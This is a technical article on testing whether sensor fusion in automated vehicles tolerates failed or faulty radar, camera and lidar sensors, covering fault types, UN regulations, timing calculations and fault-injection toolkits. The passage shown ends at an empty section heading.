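# Testing whether sensor fusion in automated vehicles tolerates a failed or faulty sensor

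## Sensors, fusion and the meaning of fault tolerance

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose computers do some or all of the driving. It measures its surroundings with several kinds of sensor, usually radar and cameras and often lidar. In a step called sensor fusion, its software combines their data into one estimate of where the road and the other vehicles are. One reason to fit several sensors is that the rest may be enough if one fails. Engineers can test this by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a fault, or its effect, into the system. They might cut off the data from the forward radar, or add 20 m to every distance it measures. They then record whether the fusion algorithm still tracks the vehicle ahead, whether the automated vehicle detects the fault, and whether it drives on safely or stops safely.

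### What each sensor measures

A car radar transmits radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 GHz, and uses their echoes to calculate an object's distance, direction and speed of approach or retreat. The transmitted frequency changes steadily during each sweep. An echo from an object 60 m away arrives 0.4 microseconds after transmission, when the radar is transmitting at a slightly different frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. The object's motion also shifts the echo's frequency through the Doppler effect. At 77 GHz, an object approaching at 10 m/s raises it by about 5 kHz. Brühl, Ewecker and colleagues (2024) state in *Making Radar Detections Safe for Autonomous Driving* that common modern car radars have a range of over 200 m and an accuracy of 0.1 m.

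Radar is weaker at measuring direction. An error of one degree misplaces a car 60 m ahead by about a metre to the side, and at 120 m by about two metres, enough to put its lane in doubt. Radar is also poor at telling kinds of object apart, and its data are noisy. Echoes from the road surface, or signals that bounce off a second object on the way back, can register as objects that do not exist. Metal returns a strong echo, while wood, according to *AD²* (2026), is nearly transparent to radar.

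A camera records fine detail, which makes it the best sensor for recognising traffic signs, lane markings and types of road user. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of fusion techniques, lists night driving and glare from direct sunlight among its weaknesses. Cameras are also weak at measuring distance, because software has to infer depth from geometry, for instance from how wide the car ahead appears in the image. If that car is 30 pixels wide at 60 m, an error of two pixels in the width shifts the estimated distance by 4 m. At 120 m, the same error shifts the estimate by 16 m.

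Lidar emits laser pulses and times their return to build an accurate three-dimensional map of the surfaces around the vehicle. It resolves horizontal and vertical position much better than radar. However, common models do not measure speed directly, and rain, snow and especially fog degrade performance. Lidar is also expensive, which *REOcc* (2025), a paper on fusing camera and radar, cites as a reason for not using it.

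Distance and closing speed matter most when following another vehicle on a motorway, and a forward radar measures both well. The following example compares radar with a camera, using invented but plausible numbers. A car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 60 m (two seconds) behind another car at the same speed. Its radar measures distance with an error of 0.5 m (one standard deviation, so about two thirds of readings lie within half a metre of the true distance). Its camera has an error of 4 m. Subtracting two camera distances taken one second apart gives a closing speed with an error of about 5.7 m/s (√2 × 4 m, over one second), so the camera data could fail to show that the car ahead has slowed by 5 m/s. Averaging over many images reduces the error but takes time, whereas the radar measures closing speed in a single scan.

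### From echo to brakes

In that car, the radar's processor first suppresses interference and converts the raw signal into a spectrum, in which a reflecting surface appears as a peak. A peak far enough above the noise becomes a detection, a point with a distance, an angle, a speed and a signal strength. Later filters usually keep strong reflections and drop weak ones to keep false alarms rare. Brühl and colleagues consider this inadequate where a developer has to guarantee a very low failure rate, because some weak reflections come from real obstacles.

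The car ahead typically produces several detections, which software groups into one object, such as a vehicle 60 m away with a closing speed of zero. The camera's software separately finds a car at, say, 57 m. The fusion algorithm matches the two and merges them into a track, a running estimate of position and speed that each new measurement updates. Planning software then compares the track with the gap the car should keep. SAE's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Operating Characteristics and User Interface* (2021) describes adaptive cruise control as following the vehicle ahead at a preselected time gap by controlling the engine, the powertrain or the brakes. If the track shows the gap shrinking too far, the planner requests a deceleration and the motion controller brakes. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020) describes a generic architecture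 in which the perception unit feeds every other unit of the driving software, so a wrong distance can affect all of them.

This example uses object-level fusion, in which software detects objects from each sensor separately and the algorithm combines the resulting lists. In feature-level fusion, one neural network combines the sensors' intermediate data and then detects objects. Weak evidence from two sensors can then add up to a detection that neither would have supported alone. *REOcc* cites one camera-radar network, CRN, that performs about as well as lidar-based detectors, and better at longer distances.

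Some designs fuse data at both the feature level and the object level. RadarNet, covered in the survey *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025), merges radar and lidar features early and associates radar data with objects later, but it remains susceptible to radar noise. The design affects what a tester can observe. With object-level fusion, the tester can compare the radar's object list with the camera's. A feature-level network may not produce a separate radar list, and bad radar data can distort an object that the camera data alone would have placed correctly.

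### Faults, errors and failures

A fault is a defect or abnormal condition, an error is the wrong value it produces, and a failure is the loss of an intended function that may result. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, take this sequence from ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics. For example, the fault might be a loss of gain in an amplifier in the radar's receiver. The echo from the car ahead then falls below the detection threshold, and the error is that the radar's object list is empty. If the car then stops keeping its distance, that function has failed.

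If the camera still supplies a distance and the fusion algorithm uses it, the last step does not happen and the function survives. Fault tolerance is this ability to deliver a specified function despite specified faults. An error in a subsystem can also be a fault for the system around it, according to FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving. A radar failure is therefore a fault in the larger system that fuses the data.

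Testers distinguish silent failures, where a sensor stops delivering data, from erroneous data, where the sensor keeps delivering values that look valid but are wrong. Silent failures are usually easier to handle, because the receiving software expects messages at regular intervals and can use a timer to detect a missing one. The algorithm can then continue using only the camera, which has a 4 m error.

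If the radar reports 80 m instead of 60 m, on time and in the correct format, the timer will not detect the error. A cruise control set to a two-second gap would accelerate, since 80 m is more than it needs. Only a comparison with other information can reveal the error. The camera's distance estimates are coarse, so a discrepancy of 20 m stands out, but one of 5 m is well within their ordinary noise. Even a large discrepancy between two sensors does not show which of them is wrong. If the algorithm weights each sensor by its usual precision, the result will be close to the radar's false value. Fusion can also hide a problem. Possenti and colleagues point out that methods which successfully mask a degraded sensor do not necessarily identify it.

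In practice, the two are hard to separate. An object list that arrives on time but empty is erroneous if there is a car ahead and correct if the road is empty. Chevrolet's *Troubleshooting Adaptive Cruise Control* tells owners that the system holds the selected cruising speed when it detects no vehicle ahead, so it behaves the same way whether it has missed a car or there is none. A Porsche service bulletin, summarised in Vehicle Service Pros' *TSB*, lists featureless roads, along with snow and ice, as conditions in which adaptive cruise control may disengage with a fault message. A plausible explanation is that a road with almost nothing to reflect the signal is hard to distinguish from a blocked sensor.

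### Fail-safe, degraded and fail-operational

The Porsche system is also fail-safe, meaning that the function ends in a way that avoids harm. When ice or snow blocks the distance sensor, the cruise control disengages and displays a message. The driver, who was responsible throughout, then controls the speed.

A system in a degraded mode keeps operating with reduced capability. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a combustion engine's limp-home mode, which lets the trip continue at lower speed. A car that has lost its radar might likewise slow down and leave a longer gap to the vehicle ahead to allow for the camera's larger error.

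A fail-operational function continues at least until the vehicle is in a safe condition or a person has taken over. For example, a car with two electronic steering motors steers as before if one shuts down and the other can supply all the torque required.

Stolte and colleagues reserve "fail-operational" for systems that keep their full nominal performance, and call anything less "fail-degraded". Several of the publications they reviewed use "fail-operational" more widely, to include systems that only maintain a core function until they reach a defined state. The wider sense fits the loss of a sensor better, because a car without its forward radar will seldom perform as well as before but may still have to keep driving for a while.

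Their scheme assigns the system a value *o(f)* for each combination of faults *f*: 1 if the system stays safe and keeps providing its function, 0 if it stays safe but stops providing it, and −1 otherwise. If the value is 1, comparing available with nominal performance determines whether the system is fail-operational or fail-degraded. The classification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A steering motor that shuts itself down is fail-safe, while the steering as a whole may be fail-operational. Similarly, a radar that switches itself off after an internal fault can be fail-safe as a component, but whether the car is safe depends on everything else in it.

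A finding that a system is fault tolerant holds only for the faults considered. Ten distinct faults allow 1,023 combinations, and a single combination that the design does not cover is enough to refute a claim that the system as a whole is fault tolerant. Testers therefore need to report which fault they injected.

### Malfunctions and performance limits

A sensor can also perform inadequately without being broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the ISO 26262 series, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a radar with a dead amplifier. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards from systems whose specification or performance is insufficient, and excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. It applies, for example, when rain weakens an intact radar's signal, perhaps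 by leaving a film of water on the cover, so that the radar detects the car ahead at 50 m but no longer at 60 m.

The fusion algorithm can receive the same input in both cases, since the car ahead vanishes from the radar's list either way, but the remedies differ. A self-test may find the dead amplifier, and a spare radar can take over. The wet radar may well pass its self-test, and the same rain would impair a second unit of the same type behind the same bumper. For the wet radar, the developer has to improve the sensor, add one that works on a different principle, or restrict the conditions in which the function may operate.

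The boundary is partly a convention. ISO (2022) acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, meaning design faults, but separates them because they require different measures. Its list of causes covered by ISO 21448 includes poor robustness to variations in sensor input and the heuristics used for fusion. A broken radar can arguably fall under both standards, one for the defect and the other for a fusion algorithm that performs poorly with reduced input. Many perception researchers ignore the distinction and use "fault" for both rain and dead amplifiers, as Possenti and colleagues do knowingly. The wording may change, since ISO lists ISO 21448 as due for revision, and in March 2026 the vocabulary part of the next edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* was at its second working draft.

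### Who has to respond

How well a vehicle must cope with a fault by itself depends on the role of its human occupant. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5, by the roles of the user and the system. These are the roles the designer intended, so a driver who neglects the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

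At Levels 1 and 2, driver assistance, the system controls speed, steering or both, but the driver watches the road and must respond to a fault at once. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system drives and watches the road, and the user must be ready to take over. According to FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), where DDT means dynamic driving task, that duty covers evident vehicle failures as well as explicit requests from the system. The design at Levels 4 and 5 does not assume such a user, so the system must provide the fallback, within specified operating conditions at Level 4 and without that limit at Level 5.

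If the radar stops sending data in the car 60 m behind another, Level 2 requires a clear warning and an attentive driver. At Level 3, the car must keep its distance using the remaining sensors until the user has had time to look up and take the wheel, and regulators impose further legal duties. At Level 4, the car must reach safety without the user's help. Stolte and colleagues describe a design for this, Safe Halt, from the German research project UNICAR*agil*. During normal driving, the main system keeps planning an emergency path to a suitable stopping place. If the main system can no longer drive safely, a separate unit follows the latest path to a standstill, using its own obstacle detection to avoid a collision.

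## What the vehicle must do after a sensor fails

A tester has to decide what will count as a pass before injecting a fault, because almost any behaviour looks defensible afterwards. If the radar stops sending data, for example, a tester could explain braking as a reaction to the fault or driving on as tolerance of it. A usable pass criterion specifies the traffic situation, the fault and its duration, the acceptable responses, and numerical limits on the outcome, such as the smallest allowed gap to the car ahead. Some of these limits come from regulations, and the tester has to calculate the others from speeds, gaps and braking distances.

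### Four possible responses

After losing a sensor, a car can continue unchanged, continue in a degraded mode, ask a person to take over, or stop by itself.

Continuing unchanged makes sense only if the remaining sensors can do everything the function requires, including measuring the distance to a lead car that brakes hard. A car with two equally capable forward radars might qualify after losing one. It then has no spare, so the criterion should also limit how long it may continue, for instance to the end of the trip. A degraded mode is justified if the remaining sensors are adequate at a lower speed or with a longer following gap.

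A takeover requires an available person, and the car must keep driving safely until that person has control. Stopping doesn't depend on a person and ends driving with a missing sensor, but it leaves a slow or stationary car in traffic that may be moving at 30 m/s.

Which response is preferable depends largely on the human's role. A Level 2 system can warn the driver and disengage, because the driver is already watching the road. Continuing without a warning would be worse, because the driver would be supervising the system without knowing that it perceives less than before. A Level 3 car issues a request to take over, called a transition demand, keeps driving in the meantime, and stops if nobody responds. A Level 4 vehicle must either keep driving safely or reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it has normally stopped.

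### Automated lane keeping: UN Regulation 157

The most detailed rules concern Level 3. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), which control steering and speed on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h without continuous input from the driver. The car in the example, travelling at 108 km/h, could be using one.

The regulation uses "failure" for what is a fault at the level of the fusion system. An ordinary failure is "any single failure specific to the operation of the ALKS", and the first example is a single sensor failure. A severe failure affects safe operation and has a very low probability, similar to that assumed for essential components such as an electronic control unit. A single sensor failure counts as severe only "when accompanied by another influence affecting the safe operation of the system". A radar failure on a clear day is therefore ordinary,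 but one that happens while low sun is blinding the camera is arguably severe, although the regulation does not define "influence".

When the system detects an ordinary failure that affects its ability to meet the regulation, it must immediately issue a transition demand. Within 4 s, the demand must escalate and include a haptic warning, one the driver can feel. Meanwhile the system must keep operating. It may slow the car, but may stop it only if the situation requires. If the driver does not respond, a minimum risk manoeuvre begins, no sooner than 10 s after the start of the demand. It brings the car to a standstill with the hazard lights on and a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin immediately and the braking may be harder.

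If the driver in the example never responds and the car holds its speed until the manoeuvre begins, the car covers 300 m in those 10 s, then takes another 7.5 s and 112.5 m to stop. It therefore has to drive without its radar for at least 17.5 s.

The regulation allows for the possibility that a system may no longer meet the requirements after a severe failure, but not after an ordinary one. Classing a single sensor failure as ordinary is therefore stricter on the manufacturer than classing it as severe. While waiting for the driver to take over, the car must still use its remaining sensors to avoid hitting a lead car that brakes as hard as it can.

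The rules leave little room for a vehicle to continue unchanged after a sensor fails. One clause requires a transition demand only for failures that affect compliance, so it might not apply to a car with a capable spare radar. But another clause allows the system to be used only while no failure affects "the safe operation or the functionality" of the system, and normally requires a transition demand as soon as that condition is no longer met. Continuing in a degraded mode has a firmer basis, because the system must set its maximum speed according to current environmental and sensor conditions.

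The vehicle can respond to a fault only after detecting it, so Regulation 157 requires continuous self-checks for failures and for sensor range. One example it gives is confirming, after the vehicle starts, that the system has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared detection range. This check could reveal that a radar has lost much of its range, if there is a distant object to detect, but it would miss a radar that adds 20 m to every distance. That error would make the check easier to pass, since with a declared range of 150 m, an object at 130 m would appear to be at 150 m.

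The deadline for the transition demand also starts when the vehicle detects the fault, so a slow self-check delays every later step without breaching the 4 s or the 10 s limit. A tester should instead time the response from when the fault is injected.

### The 2026 UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved UN Regulation 185 and a companion, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both cover automated driving systems in general, whereas Regulation 157 covers a single function. A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the contracting parties six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it takes effect at the end of that period, around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had predicted that both regulations would enter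 into force in roughly a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

The global technical regulation belongs to a different treaty and does not automatically apply to vehicles. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, the vote establishes the text, and each contracting party is then expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it. A party that decides it cannot do so tells the World Forum why.

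Neither text sets a specific pass/fail criterion for a radar that stops sending data. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The session report appears in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. As a general benchmark, UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the World Forum, says the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

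GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers performance under the two regulations in nominal, critical and failure situations. When automated driving cannot continue, the vehicle must fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", the new name for the minimal risk condition. In May 2026, shortly before the vote, drafters proposed adding this fallback to an annex table of the global technical regulation, with a deceleration of 4 m/s², the same figure as in Regulation 157 (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A parallel proposal for Regulation 185, also on GlobalAutoRegs, replaced the older term "minimal risk manoeuvre".

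A manufacturer must report a system's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. This is a weak definition of failure to use in testing. SAE, the engineering standards body, pointed out in an April 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs that the text does not require a report if the vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or if conflicts with other traffic occur on the way. If a car lost its radar and stopped just beyond a blind bend, the manufacturer would not have to report the unsafe stop under this requirement. The pass criterion must therefore also cover where and how the vehicle stops.

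Work on the rules continued after the vote. GlobalAutoRegs summarises papers from September and October 2026, including a UK paper on open questions about the mitigated risk condition, such as how to define it and what the vehicle must do afterwards. Another UK paper identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provision. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that the system should go straight to fallback if too little time remains for a handover, or if the handover time runs out without the user suitably engaging. A sensor fault can easily cause either situation.

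China has published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it requires a Level 3 system to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over.

### Driverless operation and driver assistance

In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already applies to driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route, and to automated valet parking. A driverless lorry running between two depots by motorway would most closely match the example.

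The regulation requires the system to diagnose its own faults and failures and evaluate whether it can still perform the entire driving task. If a fault does not significantly compromise performance, the system must "respond safely", which can include continuing to drive. The regulation's definition of a control strategy explicitly includes temporary restrictions such as a lower maximum speed. If a failure prevents the system from driving, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, again aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s², and stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. It may leave the stopped state only after self-checks or an operator has confirmed that the cause is gone.

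Nobody may take over driving while the vehicle is moving, even if it has a driver's seat, because switching between automated and manual driving is allowed only at a standstill. A remote operator may assist but may not drive. The regulation therefore relies far more than Regulation 157 on the judgement that performance remains sufficient, but it gives no number for what counts as sufficient. The manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, and the benchmark is that risk should not exceed that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service.

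UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires a Level 2 assistance system to detect failures that affect safe operation, and gives sensor blockage and misalignment as examples. The requirement therefore covers some erroneous data as well as missing data, since a misaligned radar keeps reporting objects, but in the wrong direction. After detecting a failure, the system must end the affected assistance safely, gradually if that is safe, and inform the driver. Features that do not depend on the failed part may stay on if the driver can easily see which ones are still working. For example, cruise control might stop while lane centring, which relies mainly on the camera, continues.

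Under Regulation 171, the driver is supposed to be in charge throughout, so there is no countdown to an automatic stop after a fault. The driver must be able to control the effects of a failure, allowing for reaction time. The manufacturer must also document each performance limit that the system cannot recognise, such as rain shortening the radar's range, and justify why the system remains safe.

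### How much time the car has

None of these rules states how quickly a car must notice that its radar has failed. The situation determines that limit, which safety engineers call the fault-tolerant time interval. It runs from when a fault occurs to when a hazardous event could occur if no safety mechanism acts. The car has to detect the fault, react by choosing and commanding a response, and carry out the manoeuvre within this interval.

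In the example, both cars travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 60 m. Suppose the lead car starts braking at 6 m/s² at the moment the radar stops sending data, and the following car does nothing. After t seconds the gap has shrunk by ½ × 6 × t² = 3t² metres, so the cars collide after about 4.5 s, which is the fault-tolerant time interval for this situation.

The following car has to begin braking well before then. The lead car needs 75 m to stop (30² ÷ (2 × 6)), which together with the gap gives the following car 135 m. If it also brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 75 m for braking, and the remaining 60 m allow a delay of 2 s. If it brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 112.5 m, and the remaining 22.5 m allow 0.75 s. In general, for a speed *v*, a gap *g* and decelerations *a* for the lead car and *b* for the follower, where *b* is no greater than *a*, the longest permissible delay is

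(*g* + *v*²/2*a* − *v*²/2*b*) / *v*.

Detection, reaction and the build-up of brake pressure all have to fit into this delay. If the radar sends a message every 0.05 s and the fusion software classifies it as silent after three missing messages, detection takes 0.15 s. Adding 0.1 s for the planner to switch to its fallback and the equivalent of 0.3 s for the brakes to take effect gives a total of 0.55 s, which is within even the tighter limit. With erroneous data, the software might have to compare radar and camera for a full second before it can confirm a discrepancy. The total would then be 1.4 s, and the car would avoid a collision only if it braked harder than 4 m/s².

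Under Regulation 157, any deceleration demand above 5 m/s² is an emergency manoeuvre, which the car may begin only when there is an imminent risk of collision. The car must therefore detect that the lead car is braking, and without the radar it has to do this with the camera. If it has detected only that its radar has failed, it would brake more gently, which also gives drivers behind more time to respond. A driver following 60 m behind at the same speed, in a car that can brake at 6 m/s², has 3.25 s to respond if the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², and 2 s if it brakes at 6 m/s².

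An undetected error can also use up the safety margin before anything dangerous happens. If the fusion algorithm accepts a radar distance that is 20 m too long, the cruise control will settle 40 m behind the lead car while the system reports 60 m. The drive may look normal for an hour. If the lead car then brakes at 6 m/s², the permissible delay is 1.3 s if the following car brakes equally hard, and less than 0.1 s if it brakes at 4 m/s². The pass criterion should therefore include the time at which the lead car brakes as well as the time of the fault.

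The same arithmetic applies in a degraded mode. Assume the camera and brakes together need 1.5 s to respond to a braking lead car, and the car brakes at 4 m/s². It would need a gap of 82.5 m to keep following at 30 m/s. Opening that gap takes time, but slowing down immediately reduces the gap the car needs. At 27 m/s behind a lead car still doing 30 m/s, it needs only 57 m, which it already has. The car can therefore restore its margin by promptly slowing by 3 m/s, and open the larger gap afterwards.

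At Level 3, a driver takeover cannot handle the same emergency, because the driver has at least 10 s to respond before the minimum risk manoeuvre, while the lead car's braking leaves at most 2 s. Measuring how quickly drivers take over belongs in tests of the fallback itself.

### Finding the limit by simulation

For systems more complicated than two cars in a lane, developers can find the interval by injecting faults into a simulation. In an early example, *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving* (Juez Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues, 2017) studied the steering of a small urban car that located itself with a precise form of GPS. The simulated car drove through a curve at a city intersection at up to 45 km/h.

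The researchers first set the criteria for passing. The lane was 2.5 m wide and the car 1.19 m, which left 0.655 m on each side, so any larger lateral error counted as a failure. The steering also had to stay short of its limits. They then ran the drive without a fault and repeated it with extra software blocks that corrupted the position signal or the steering command, varying how long each fault lasted. The fault-free run shows whether the car leaves its lane even with good data, which would be a problem that the injected fault did not cause.

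The paper's main result was that the car could tolerate a permanent failure of the position signal for 177 ms, or about 2.2 m of travel at 45 km/h. This number is hard to generalise. The paper also gives worst-case intervals of 625 ms for the position signal and 645 ms for the steering, and its text does not reconcile them with the 177 ms. All three would change with a different lane width or curve, and the experiment did not include radar or distance keeping. The method is easier to generalise than the numbers. A tester sets the limit, lengthens the fault until the car exceeds it, and requires fault handling to finish in less time than that.

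### A criterion for the example

A tester can combine these pieces into a criterion for a Level 3 car before the test. The car follows a lead car at a distance of 60 m on a dry road, with both travelling at 30 m/s. The Level 3 car's radar then permanently stops sending data. In one set of runs, the lead car brakes at 6 m/s² at various moments between the fault injection and the end of the waiting period. In another set, the lead car keeps its speed. The Level 3 car's driver never responds in either set.

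| Check | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the lead car | None | Regulation 157 |
| Delay before effective braking, if the gap is still 60 m and the speeds are equal | 2 s when braking at 6 m/s²; 0.75 s at 4 m/s² | Braking distances |
| Transition demand | Within 0.5 s of the injection | Tester's choice; the rule counts from detection |
| Escalation of the demand | Within 4 s of its start | Regulation 157 |
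| Start of the minimum risk manoeuvre | At least 10 s after the start of the demand | Regulation 157 |
| Deceleration during that manoeuvre | Aim of 4 m/s² or less, unless a collision is imminent | Regulation 157 |
| Final state | Standstill, hazard lights on, in a suitable place that the tester has defined | Regulation 157 and tester's choice |

The table would need changes for other levels of automation. For a driverless vehicle, it loses the rows about the transition demand, and the tester has to specify how long the vehicle may continue in a degraded mode. For driver assistance, the main limit is how much time the driver has left to respond. If the car takes 0.5 s to detect the fault and warn, a driver who relies on the warning has 1.5 s to reach a braking deceleration of 6 m/s².

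### Full redundancy or a quick stop

A manufacturer can meet such a criterion with enough spare sensors to continue at full performance, or with just enough to stop safely. Juez Uriagereka and colleagues argue that the most critical functions of a highly automated car cannot simply shut down, and that a very tight fault-tolerant time interval may require a redundant component. Stopping is also dangerous, because a car at a standstill in a motorway lane can be hit by any approaching driver who fails to notice it. Regulation 157 addresses this danger by allowing speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. To do this after the forward radar has failed, the system still needs working sensors to the side and rear.

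A quick stop shortens the time in which a second sensor could fail. If the remaining sensors fail at a constant rate, a second, independent fault is about 200 times less likely in the 17.5 s it takes to hand over control or stop than in another hour of driving. The backup also has to perform well only briefly and at falling speed, so it is cheaper to build and easier to test. A full spare costs more and may still not help in rain, which can impair two identical radars at once. The factor of 200 doesn't apply to such shared causes because it assumes independent faults.

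For distance keeping on a motorway, the quick stop seems the better basis for safety, provided a sensor of a different type can measure the gap well enough until the car has stopped. A second radar would then mainly prevent unnecessary stops, though an operator of many vehicles may find that worth paying for. Steering leaves less choice, because if a car drifts out of its lane within a few tenths of a second of losing its position signal, a replacement signal must be available before any stop can begin.

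## Choosing the faults to inject

The criterion in the example covers one fault, a radar that permanently stops sending data. A forward radar can fail in many other ways, and in most of them it keeps sending data. Nobody can test every variant, because nine types of fault, each at four severities and with three timing patterns, already require 108 runs for a single traffic situation. The tester therefore has to choose which faults to inject, and needs to know what causes each one, what the resulting data look like and which parameters to vary.

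### Five causes and 94 routines

Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by root cause into five categories. Hardware faults are damage or ageing inside the sensor. Environmental faults come from outside the sensor, from sources such as rain, dirt or another car's radar. Calibration faults are errors in the values that describe where the sensor points and how it measures. Software faults arise in the sensor's firmware, before any neural network processes the data to detect objects. Synergistic faults occur when two causes interact. For example, heat may bend a radar's housing and turn its beam, so that reflections off nearby surfaces produce false objects that come and go with the temperature.

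Even when two causes produce the same data, the cause still matters because it determines how likely the fault is, how long it lasts and whether it affects other sensors.

The same researchers have released an open-source toolkit with 94 routines for corrupting recorded sensor data, of which 41 are for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Of the radar routines, 11 are environmental and six are software faults, with three in each of the other categories. The recordings come from Boreas, a public dataset of drives in different seasons. Its radar is a research scanner that scans a full circle four times a second and records echo strength by direction and distance, but not speed. The forward radar in the example is fixed, sends 20 messages a second and measures speed directly. Some routines therefore need adapting, and injecting a speed error needs a new routine.

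Most routines have four severity levels: mild, moderate, severe and extreme. Two sets of radar levels use physical formulas, one for signal absorbed by rain and one for failed antenna elements. The researchers chose the other levels heuristically, with values that increase from one level to the next. They did not calibrate any level against measurements of damaged sensors, so a "severe" misalignment and a "severe" loss of gain may not be equally dangerous or equally rare. They advise reading the results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures.

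The toolkit applies faults in bursts, which are unbroken runs of faulty frames. The tester can specify each burst in a plan or let the program draw them at random, and can leave clean frames at both ends for comparison. For every frame, the program records the fault, its category and severity, the affected part of the sensor and the random seeds, so others can recreate the corrupted frame exactly. Each frame gets at most one fault. The toolkit has three ready-made radar combinations, but none pairs an ageing amplifier with rain. To combine them, a tester could probably run the program again on its own output, but would then have to merge the two sets of labels.

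### A list for the forward radar

| Fault | Possible causes | What the data look like | Parameters to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Software crash, lost power or connection | No messages, or empty ones | Start and duration |
| Frozen or delayed frames | Overloaded processor, wrong timestamps | Plausible objects in old positions | Age of the frame, correct or false timestamp |
| Range or speed bias | Timing error, temperature drift | Real objects at a wrong distance or speed | Size, sign, sudden or gradual onset |
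| Angular misalignment | Minor collision, ageing bracket | All objects turned by the same angle | Horizontal and vertical angle |
| Gain loss | Ageing amplifier, failed antenna elements | Weak echoes, distant objects missing | Loss in decibels |
| Blocked cover | Snow, mud, film of water | Weak echoes and more noise | Loss in decibels, share of the cover |
| Interference | Other cars' radars | More noise, false objects | Strength, share of frames affected |
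| Ghost objects | Signals that bounce off several surfaces | An object where there is none | Position, speed, persistence |
| Wrongly filtered detections | Wrong threshold or region in the firmware | One real object missing, the rest normal | Threshold, region |

### Missing and outdated frames

A test should include two kinds of silent failure, one in which messages stop and one in which they keep arriving without new data. In the toolkit, a radar that fails silently still delivers frames, but they contain only zeros, so a timer that checks for missing messages would not react. For a camera, the toolkit's silent failure repeats the last good image, which most people would call a frozen picture.

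The harm from an outdated frame depends on relative speed. At 30 m/s the car covers 15 m in half a second, so a frame delayed by 0.5 s shows a stationary obstacle 100 m ahead at 115 m. A car 60 m ahead that is also doing 30 m/s appears at the correct distance until it brakes. One second after it starts braking at 6 m/s², the true gap is 57 m, but the delayed frame shows 59.25 m and a closing speed of 3 m/s instead of 6 m/s. This 2.25 m error matters less than the lost time. If the following car brakes at 4 m/s², it must start within 0.75 s of the lead car to avoid a collision, and the fault uses up 0.5 s of that.

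A test with two cars at a steady speed will pass even if frames are delayed or frozen. The tester needs a braking lead car or a stationary obstacle to reveal these faults. The timestamp also matters, because the fusion algorithm can allow for the car's own movement if an old frame carries its true time of measurement.

The toolkit delays radar data by one, two, four or eight frames. That is 0.25 to 2 s for the research scanner but would be 0.05 to 0.4 s for a radar that sends 20 messages a second, so testers should set the delay in seconds rather than frames.

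### Wrong distance or speed

If the radar's frequency sweep is 1% steeper than the software assumes, a car at 60 m appears at 60.6 m, and larger errors are possible. Murtala, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fault-Induced Signal Distortion in FMCW Automotive Radar*, simulated a 77 GHz radar facing a single car at distances from 5 to 100 m. They injected five faults in turn into the waveform generator, the transmitter and the receiver: added noise, a doubled signal, an inverted signal, a constant offset and a delay.

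Doubling or inverting the signal did not affect the measured distance, which depends on the signal's frequency, not its strength. A delay in the transmitter or receiver caused no missed detections beyond the usual few at start-up, but the measured distance was wrong by about 10 m whether the car was near or far. With the same delay in the waveform generator, the radar did not detect the car at all. An offset in the receiver also prevented detection. An offset in the waveform generator produced, for a moving car, an error about as large as the true distance, which is consistent with the radar reporting an object almost touching the bumper. The same type of fault can therefore cause an empty list or a false obstacle, depending on the component.

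These results help more in choosing which kinds of error to inject than in choosing their size, because the magnitudes were settings in a simulation tool. Murtala and colleagues also did not evaluate speed errors, so the tester has to design those with little guidance. If the radar reports every closing speed 5 m/s too low, a lead car braking at 6 m/s² seems to hold its speed or pull away for the first 0.8 s, but the software could still detect that the measured gap is shrinking. A harder test adds a distance error that grows by 5 m every second, so that the false distance and speed agree.

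### A radar that points the wrong way

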